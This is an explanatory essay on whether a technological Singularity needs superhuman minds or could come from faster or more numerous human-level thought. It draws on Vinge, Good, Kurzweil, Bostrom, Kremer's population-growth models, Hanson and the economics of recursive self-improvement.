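# Does the Singularity require new kinds of minds, or can faster human-level thought bring it about?

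## What the Singularity is and what the two sides dispute

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical period in which technological progress speeds up so much that human affairs change beyond prediction. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and the heads of AI companies have all used the term, but they disagree about what would cause a Singularity. On the new-minds view, it requires minds more capable than any human's, either AI systems or people with enhanced brains. On the human-thought view, collective human thought and its technology already form a system that speeds itself up, and more and faster human-level thought would be enough.

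Both views rest on a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its own input. Engineers use good tools to make better tools, and an AI system that does AI research helps make its successor. The two sides dispute whether human-level thought alone can drive this loop fast enough to bring about the Singularity.

### Where the word comes from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word "singularity" into print in this sense in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He attributed this to technology in general and mentioned no new kind of mind. But he gave the matter only one sentence, which is thin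 evidence of what von Neumann would have said if pressed.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the word a more specific meaning. In a recollection reprinted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s entry *Singularity*, he says he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His idea then was that things would be very different soon after a human-equivalent intelligence arrived, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. In January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*, he wrote instead about intelligences greater than human, and compared what lay beyond them to the centre of a black hole.

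The fullest statement came ten years later in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge thought von Neumann had "normal progress" in mind, and argued instead that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, people would get more technical riches than they could absorb. Vinge also described how the Singularity might not happen. If nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, hardware performance would level off, bringing a golden age but also an end to progress. Vinge did not expect this, and would have been surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

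The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the idea famous, is harder to place on either side because he describes an acceleration that starts from human thought and ends in a different order of mind. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of evolution, in which the methods from one stage create the next. This does not require a new kind of mind, and he adds that civilisation is already a joint effort of humans and machines. But in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the process culminates in a merger of biological thinking with technology, after which people are vastly smarter. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold gain in effective intelligence through merging with AI by 2045.

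### Linear, exponential and singular growth

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, where y grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero. If x is the time left until some date, the formula describes singular growth, which would reach infinity on that date if the equation held until then. The table compares singular growth with two more familiar kinds. All three quantities start at 1 and at first grow by about a tenth a year.

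| Year | Linear: add 0.1 a year | Exponential: multiply by 1.1 a year | Singular: 10 ÷ (10 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity always takes a little over seven years to double. The singular one doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in fifteen months. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, exponential growth adds an amount proportional to the current size x, and this singular curve adds an amount proportional to x². Growth follows the singular curve if having more technology raises the percentage growth rate as well as the base it applies to. Any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is super-exponential, but not necessarily singular. For example, the "double exponential" trend that Kurzweil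 claims for computing would keep getting steeper without reaching infinity on any date.

Real processes do not reach infinity, because something runs out first, and neither Vinge nor Kurzweil, the word's main promoters, thought otherwise. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) took the word to mean a place where the rules change, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and that the rupture will only be how they appear to unenhanced people. The shape of the growth curve still matters to the dispute. A steady exponential has no special date, because every stretch looks the same when rescaled. Anyone who expects technology's ordinary growth to produce a Singularity therefore has to show either that the growth is faster than exponential or that people can no longer keep up at some particular speed.

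### Good's argument

The classic case for the new-minds view comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in a 1965 article that Vinge and Kurzweil both quote. It has three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. The machine can therefore design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself.
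3. Those machines do the same in their turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine is the last invention that people need to make.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A machine that designs better than any human would not necessarily be able to design something better than itself, and each improvement could be harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later formalized the argument, making such assumptions explicit. If Good's argument works, an ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient for an explosion. The new-minds view also claims that such a machine is necessary, which does not follow from Good's argument. The human-thought view denies only that the machine is necessary.

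Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described an earlier version that starts from a lower point. Good imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow. Since Newton was human, the trigger here is roughly the top of the human range. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, Good's fallback was to breed people specially, which would also require new kinds of minds. But Good thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

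### Vinge's four routes

Vinge's 1993 essay lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Researchers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The interface between person and computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

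All four are meant as routes to new minds, but only superhuman computers and biologically improved brains clearly fit the new-minds view. The network route combines ordinary people and their machines, which are what the human-thought view relies on, and it produces a new mind only if the whole network deserves to be called one. Whether a person using an interface counts as a new mind is a matter of degree. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence, but few people would call that pair a new kind of mind.

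Vinge's later talks make the boundary even less clear. In his 2005 notes, he remarked that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If that is right, the world passed the threshold of greater-than-human intelligence long ago without a Singularity, so the kind of superiority matters a great deal. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept "computer networks plus humanity" on the list, but noted that the human side has only a few billion people to draw on, however good the networks get, while the machine side has much more room to grow. This limit is a problem for anyone who relies on human numbers alone, though less so for someone who would let machines do human-like thinking.

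### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were treating three different theses about the Singularity as one. Each thesis has a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

The school of Accelerating Change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. This school is closest to the human-thought view because it treats AI as one more milestone in an acceleration already under way in human society.

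Vinge's own school, the Event Horizon, holds that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on human brains, which have produced all progress so far. In the strong version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what a superhuman intelligence would do would have to be at least as intelligent. The Intelligence Explosion, which Yudkowsky credits to Good and also defends, adds a feedback loop in which minds improved by technology go on to improve that technology further. Both schools support the new-minds view.

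The strong form of the Intelligence Explosion depends on a threshold, an idea borrowed from nuclear fission. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggered an average of 0.9, a first success would lead to about ten improvements in all, counting itself, before the process died out. If each triggered 1.1, the process would keep growing until it met some limit. The same arithmetic applies to improvements in things other than minds, so an economy or a research community could in principle pass the threshold too. In that case, the human-thought view would also involve an explosion.

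Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the Event Horizon claim that nobody can forecast what happens after that arrival. It also assumes that progress will continue at a human pace after minds much faster than human brains take over the work. Kurzweil's curves are therefore poor evidence for Good's explosion, although popular accounts often present the two together.

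### Faster, more numerous or abler

"More intelligence" can mean several things, and much of the dispute depends on which is meant. A superintelligence is a mind or system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

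Working faster has different effects from adding people. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when a task can be split up, though they then have to spend time communicating. A group can also combine different knowledge and approaches.

How far speed can substitute for ability is more contentious. Vinge called a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weakly superhuman" and doubted that it came near the "strong" kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. But Vinge's main analogy for the Singularity relies on speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans run "what-ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. The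 Singularity would come from running such simulations faster still. Kurzweil's best-known illustration also relies on speed. In it, scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so speed accounts for the whole figure without any contribution from the extra intelligence.

The new-minds view is that the Singularity requires greater mental ability, and that more speed and greater numbers are not enough. One reason, given in Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), is that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. On the human-thought view, thought is also the scarce input, but society can get more of it by adding people, connecting them and giving them better tools.

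A middle position doesn't quite fit either label. In this scenario, engineers build human-level AI, which can do the intellectual work of a capable person without being qualitatively smarter, and then run it fast and in millions of copies. The minds would be new in one sense, because they are artificial, but their thinking would be of the human kind, so the human-thought view's claim about ability would still hold. One version is the speed explosion, in which fast minds design faster computers, run on those, and then design even faster ones. Vinge's remark about the 1982 panel, with its human-equivalent intelligence, comes close to this middle position.

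Bostrom's account also makes it harder to say what a Singularity requires. The three forms differ in what they can do directly, but each could in time build the others, so they can all reach the same things indirectly. A large population of fast human-level minds might set off the acceleration and soon afterwards design something more capable than itself. Faster human-level thought would then start the Singularity, but new kinds of minds might be needed to sustain it. When writers seem to disagree, one is sometimes explaining what starts a Singularity and the other what sustains it.

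### Two senses of "new architecture"

People who say the Singularity needs "a new architecture" may mean a new cognitive architecture, a mind that represents information, learns, remembers and reasons in fundamentally different ways from a human mind. Or they may mean an AI design that differs from today's, whatever kind of mind results.

A system can be unlike present AI without being unlike the human mind, and vice versa. A whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, would have a human cognitive architecture but look nothing like present AI. Engineers might also scale up a present design and find that it reasons in ways no human does. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and supposed that people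 would probably build it in their own image. Machines would design the later ones, and Good declined to guess at their principles. On that account, the intelligence explosion can start without an unfamiliar architecture and produce one later.

### How AI leaders used the word in 2026

By the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies were using the word "singularity" to describe the present. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August, collected their remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed the world "in the foothills of the singularity", and Elon Musk said that the singularity had already begun. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred "the AI exponential". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity". In December he used the phrase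 "on the eve of the singularity" instead, as Stanciuc reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026).

The wording could change in those five months without AI going backwards because the term has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Axios took it to mean the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. AI of merely human ability could meet that definition, since it doesn't specify how able the machines must be. Axios also reported that AI was not yet improving itself without people, who still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. In December, Altman worried about models "much smarter than people", which is closer to Vinge's sense of the term. He wanted limits both on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence and on how fast it may improve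 itself.

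## Human technology as a self-accelerating system

The best evidence for the view that faster human-level thought could bring about the Singularity comes from the history of population growth. For most of the past million years, the world's population grew at a rising percentage rate. Technology limited how many people the land could feed, so economists treat population in this period as a rough measure of technology. People with ordinary brains produced this acceleration, which ended in the 1960s. What it suggests about a future Singularity depends largely on why it ended.

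### More people, more ideas

A larger population produces more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. This loop works because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Inventing a new plough takes the same work whether a hundred farmers copy it or a hundred million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, ten times as many people will produce ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

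The economist Michael Kremer modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). On a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1), which falls as population grows for a given level of technology. Kremer assumes, as the early population economist Thomas Malthus did, that population rises while income per person is above a certain level and falls while it is below. If α is two-thirds, doubling A lets eight times as many people live at that income, and 1% growth in technology brings 3% growth in population.

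The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. If each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many others there are, technology's percentage growth rate is g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows three times as fast, at 3g × p. Writing c for 3g, the number of people added each year is c × p², and the solution is

p = 1 ÷ (c × (T − t))

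where t is the present date and T is the date on which population would become infinite. This is singular growth, and the derivation assumes nothing about anyone becoming cleverer.

Kremer checked the prediction against estimates reaching back to *Homo erectus*. The growth rates below are yearly averages from each date to the next in the full series.

| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
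|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1900, population rose about 400-fold and its growth rate about 185-fold. This is very far from exponential growth, in which the rate would have stayed constant, although the rate rose less than proportionally to population. Across all 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and a straight line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The share drops to 62% when Kremer corrects for the uneven lengths of the periods.

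The figures before 200 BC are shaky because they rest on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, which makes a small population seem to go with rapid growth. Average growth was also rising long before the industrial era, which counters the more serious worry that this era produces the whole result. It rose from under 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% over the next ten thousand years, and then to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600.

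Another possibility is that technology accelerates its own growth, regardless of population size. Kremer calculated that, for this effect to match the historical record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold whenever its level doubled. The level of technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

### The separated landmasses

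Comparing countries is a poor test of the theory that population drives invention, because ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, as Kremer points out, but it could use inventions from everywhere. A better test compares populations that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If the theory is right, the larger landmasses, which started with more people, should have developed technology faster.

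By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. The hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, had died out. This ranking matches the order of the regions' land areas. If population made no difference, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

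That is suggestive, but five cases are few, and a large continent has other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The model also fits the order much better than the sizes of the gaps. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36. That fit also required a value of c more than six times the one from the population series. Still, the Tasmanians, whom theorists of cultural evolution also cite, had once made bone tools and lost the skill, which shows that a small enough group can lose technology.

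### Infinity on 13 November 2026

Three decades earlier, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, had fitted nearly the same curve in *Doomsday*. The paper begins with fruit flies in milk bottles, whose population growth slows as they compete for food. The engineers reasoned that humans might behave differently because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. If a bigger coalition plays better, population growth would speed up as the population got larger.

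They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until "doomsday", when N becomes infinite. The fit put that date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the title of the paper made it Friday, 13 November 2026. The typical error was about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Kremer's regression describes almost the same curve: from 5.3 billion people in 1990, its slope also leads to infinity in about 2026.

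The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99 ÷ τ. At 3 billion people, dividing 179 by 3 and allowing for the exponent gives τ = 62 years and growth of 1.6% a year. At 8 billion, τ is 23 years and growth is 4.3%. The actual figures come from Kremer's series, DataReportal's *Digital 2026* and Our World in Data. *Digital 2026* dates the eight-billionth person to November 2022, and Our World in Data puts recent growth at 0.9%.

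| Population | Year on the curve | Growth on the curve | Actual year | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1964 | 1.6% | 1960 | 2.0% |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 4.3% | 2022 | 0.9% |

In 1960 the human population was slightly ahead of the curve's prediction. It reached 8 billion 19 years later than predicted, and was then growing at about a fifth of the rate the curve predicts for a population of that size. The curve predicts roughly 205 billion people on 1 January 2026. The actual population was about 8.3 billion on the predicted doomsday that November.

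### Why the population curve broke

Population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and has since more than halved. It slowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine or war. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) puts the global fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, down from over 5 in the 1960s, and reports a UN projection that the population will peak in 2084 at just under 10.3 billion. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for families of "just a little above two children" and doubted that anyone could easily bring them about. Fertility has since fallen most of the way to that level without the global control mechanism they had in mind.

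In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration would bring about its own end. The simple version assumes that population immediately reaches whatever level technology can support. Real families take time to have and raise children, so population lags behind technology and income per person gradually rises. Holding income steady would require population to grow at a rate of 3g × p, which rises with population. Once that rate exceeds the fastest a population can grow, incomes rise faster. Richer parents tend to have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean they give up more income for the time they spend raising them, and partly because of education and better-paid work for women. Gains from technology then raise incomes instead of population.

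For a more general reason, a loop that runs through births could never have followed the curve to its end. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the gain on each trip. Human children take about two decades to become workers and inventors, and technology has not brought that time near zero.

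Ordinary human minds drove super-exponential growth for a very long time, so the population record supports the human-thought view for the past. But they did it by growing in number, and that increase has almost stopped, so the record weakens the version of the view that relies on future population growth.

### Steps instead of a curve

The economist Robin Hanson reads much the same history as a few long stretches of steady exponential growth, with a sudden change of pace between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses estimates of total world output, and adds the growth of animal brains for comparison. One of the two fits in the paper has these eras:

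| What was growing | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting economy | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming economy | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Transitional phase | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industrial economy | 15 years | 1903 |

The average error of this fit is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best singular curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable parameters and a simple singular curve has about three. It is also not independent of Kremer's evidence, since the early output figures come mostly from population estimates. With data this rough, it is hard to tell smooth acceleration from a series of jumps in the growth rate.

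A singular growth curve implies that growth will keep accelerating, whereas Hanson's series of jumps doesn't guarantee another one. Each jump needed some innovation that earlier economies were too small or too primitive to support, and growth between jumps is only exponential. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson finds little sign in the output data that world growth accelerated between 1950 and 2003, despite all the technical change in those years.

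Hanson nevertheless thinks another jump is plausible, and calls the earlier ones singularities. Farming and industry each made the economy grow between 60 and 250 times as fast as before. Hanson forecasts that a similar jump would make the world economy double every week to a month, although dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 60 to 250 gives between three weeks and three months. Such forecasts are imprecise. In the 1998 paper, the preferred fit gives a next doubling time of about two weeks, while the fit in the table allows anything from 18 days to four years.

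Neither past jump needed a new kind of mind, since farmers and factory workers had the same sort of brain as hunters. Hanson suggests that the next jump could come from machines that can do most mental work as well as people, because human time is the one thing the whole economy is short of. These machines would not have to be smarter than people, so Hanson's position falls between the two views.

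### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil also starts from a feedback loop, but his depends on knowledge and computers rather than births, so falling fertility does not stop it. Under his law of accelerating returns, progress is exponential because each stage of technology supplies the methods for the next. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

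When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil counts five in computing, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. Across 49 machines, he found that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles each decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as about 15,000 years at the rate in the year 2000. Kurzweil puts the figure at 20,000 years because he expects the doubling time to shorten.

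The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a mathematical model of accelerating progress in computing. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a given sum buys. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then assumes that N, the resources devoted to computing, also grows exponentially, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. Under these assumptions, V and W grow double exponentially.

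Kurzweil knew that a small change to his model, such as making knowledge grow at a rate proportional to W², would make knowledge infinite in a finite time. He preferred the double exponential because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because it matched his data. The physical argument is weak, since a double exponential would also eventually outgrow any finite supply of matter. The choice therefore rests on the data, and three doubling times for one technology are not enough to determine the growth curve for technology as a whole.

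His alternative is mathematically sound, though. He suggests that a network of W items is worth about W × log(W), and adds a term of that form to the growth equation. Ord derives the same form from the theory of differential equations and shows that it produces growth in a narrow band between exponential and singular. Such growth might still be fast enough to bring about a Singularity.

Kurzweil's equations depend most on the assumption that a unit of computing power adds to knowledge at the same rate however much people already know. Economists have tested a similar assumption and found that it doesn't hold.

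### Ideas become harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Percentage growth stayed steady because the industry kept hiring researchers, and each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern, with more researchers and less growth from each, in every industry they examined.

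Equitable Growth's commentary *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the previous ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair point about wording, and it shows how much the word depends on treating exponential growth as normal. But it doesn't support the case for a Singularity, which needs the percentage growth rate to rise.

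Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had built diminishing returns into growth theory a quarter of a century earlier. In Ord's notation, his equation is

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is the amount by which it rises in a year.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.
- λ describes how researchers affect one another. At 1, twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. Below 1, they duplicate work and get in each other's way.
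- β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. At zero, past discoveries don't make the next percentage gain any harder. The higher β is, the faster the easy ideas run out.

Dividing both sides by A gives technology's percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. Kremer's simple model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. The growth rate stays constant only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset this decline. If that number grows at a rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λ × n ÷ β. Jones (1995) therefore concluded, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, that long-run growth depends on population growth. A larger population with the same n would have better technology, but its technology would not improve any faster in the long run.

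Kremer looked for values of λ and β that would fit both the ancient record and the modern one, assuming that technology now grows by 2% a year and the relevant population by 1%. He got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. With these values, ideas were already becoming harder to find during the earlier acceleration, but extra technology produced so many extra people that growth sped up anyway. The figures are rough, and a λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in the way, which Ord's version of the equation rules out. Still, they show that one equation can describe both periods, which differ in whether more output leads to more people.

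With the same β and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of technology would cut the growth rate by about a third. Society can postpone this slowdown by training a larger share of its people as researchers, but that share can't exceed 100%. A human population that peaks in 2084 therefore seems unlikely to bring about a Singularity unaided.

### Machines in place of missing people

The main reply to Jones's argument is that machines could restore the link from output to researchers. Even when extra output no longer leads to more children, it can still pay for computers. If those computers do research, more output again means more researchers, and Ord shows that Jones's equation can then produce singular growth. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI could make growth accelerate or even explode. *The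 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits them with founding this line of work. The reply requires only that machines can do the work and that a company can buy them more quickly than parents can raise a child, so the machines don't have to think better than people.

The loop may still be too weak to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and eight other economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add up the strengths of the loops. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI raises research output by 0.8%, that loop has a strength of 0.4. If existing algorithms also help researchers find new ones, with a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9. Acceleration sustains itself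 only when the total is above 1, so in this example progress fades unless something outside the loops keeps pushing it. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries is well below 1, so the AI loop would have to make up the difference.

The strength of a loop can also change over time, because slow tasks hold back fast ones. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only ten times as fast, however good the AI became. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, computers for running experiments, good data, and computing power for training. Higher output can ease some of these limits by paying for more computers and data. But shortages of electricity and capital may restrict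 how quickly companies can add computing power, and political decisions could slow deployment even if the technical conditions hold.

Ord adds that money cannot remove one limit, the time it takes to produce each new generation. That time can be much shorter in a loop made of machines than in one made of families, but companies still have to design, train and test each new system. Ord expects the super-exponential phase to end once they can't shorten that time any further. Faster thinking shortens some of these steps more than others.

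Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better at AI research (narrow capabilities) from AI that gets better at everything (broad capabilities). A feedback loop could accelerate the narrow kind, such as finding more efficient training methods, while medicine or construction progressed at much the same pace as before. Hanson's argument about diminishing returns would apply to this acceleration in one industry, since improving one small sector enormously does little for the whole economy.

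Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists, roughly estimate that the narrow loop's acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. The index combines many benchmark results to measure AI capability. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. Both numbers are very uncertain, and engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence. But the productivity gain per point has been rising, and the economists do not rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

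## The argument that intelligence belongs to groups

In Jones's equation, each researcher is a separate source of ideas. Some anthropologists and psychologists doubt that individuals are the right thing to count, because people do most of their useful thinking with knowledge and methods they got from others. On this account, humanity became powerful by forming larger and better-connected groups, and the next leap will happen the same way, so a Singularity would not need minds abler than a human's. The forecast is much less secure than the historical claim, which is mostly sound, though researchers dispute how much group size matters.

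### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) compares a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. People copy one another selectively, often without understanding why a technique works. New techniques come from lucky accidents, from combining existing ideas and from gradual improvement. After enough generations, the group has technology that no member could recreate in a lifetime. Explorers with normal brains have often failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked this kind of inherited know-how.

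People have often invented the same thing independently, as with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, take this as a sign that the ingredients were already in circulation, so it mattered less which genius put them together. They expect larger, more varied and better connected populations to innovate faster, but only up to a point. If everyone copies everyone, an early solution can crowd out a better one that nobody has developed yet. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely vanished after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908.

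They also cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, which used the variety of surnames in a county as a rough measure of differences in background. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where surnames were more varied. People with the same surname patented more if they lived in a more varied county.

Henrich had turned the idea into a formula in 2004. In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary with a spread of β, so now and then a learner does better than the person they copied. Under the distribution Henrich assumed, the best skill in the group changes in each generation by an average of

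−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. If α is seven times β, a group needs about 616 people to keep the skill, and a smaller group gradually loses it. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, the minimum is about 1,670.

Individual ability matters a great deal in this theory, even though it is a theory of groups. Population enters only through its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same small amount. Better learning that cut the typical shortfall from eight times β to seven would help as much as multiplying the population by 2.7.

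### Islands, laboratories and Tasmania

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd tested the link between population and technology using the fishing tackle of ten Pacific island groups. Two earlier tests on continents had found no effect, but they lacked data on how much the groups exchanged ideas with their neighbours. Kline and Boyd counted each group's tools and the working parts in each tool. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

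The larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii's tools had about twice as many parts on average. That supports the theory but also suggests steeply diminishing returns, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tools.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that among 40 small farming and herding societies, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food has predicted toolkits better than population density has. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) cites a tally by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds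 of all tests failed to support the population hypothesis. The theory's predictions also depend on how complexity is defined. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, replaced the models' usual definition with one from the economist Herbert Simon, population mattered much less.

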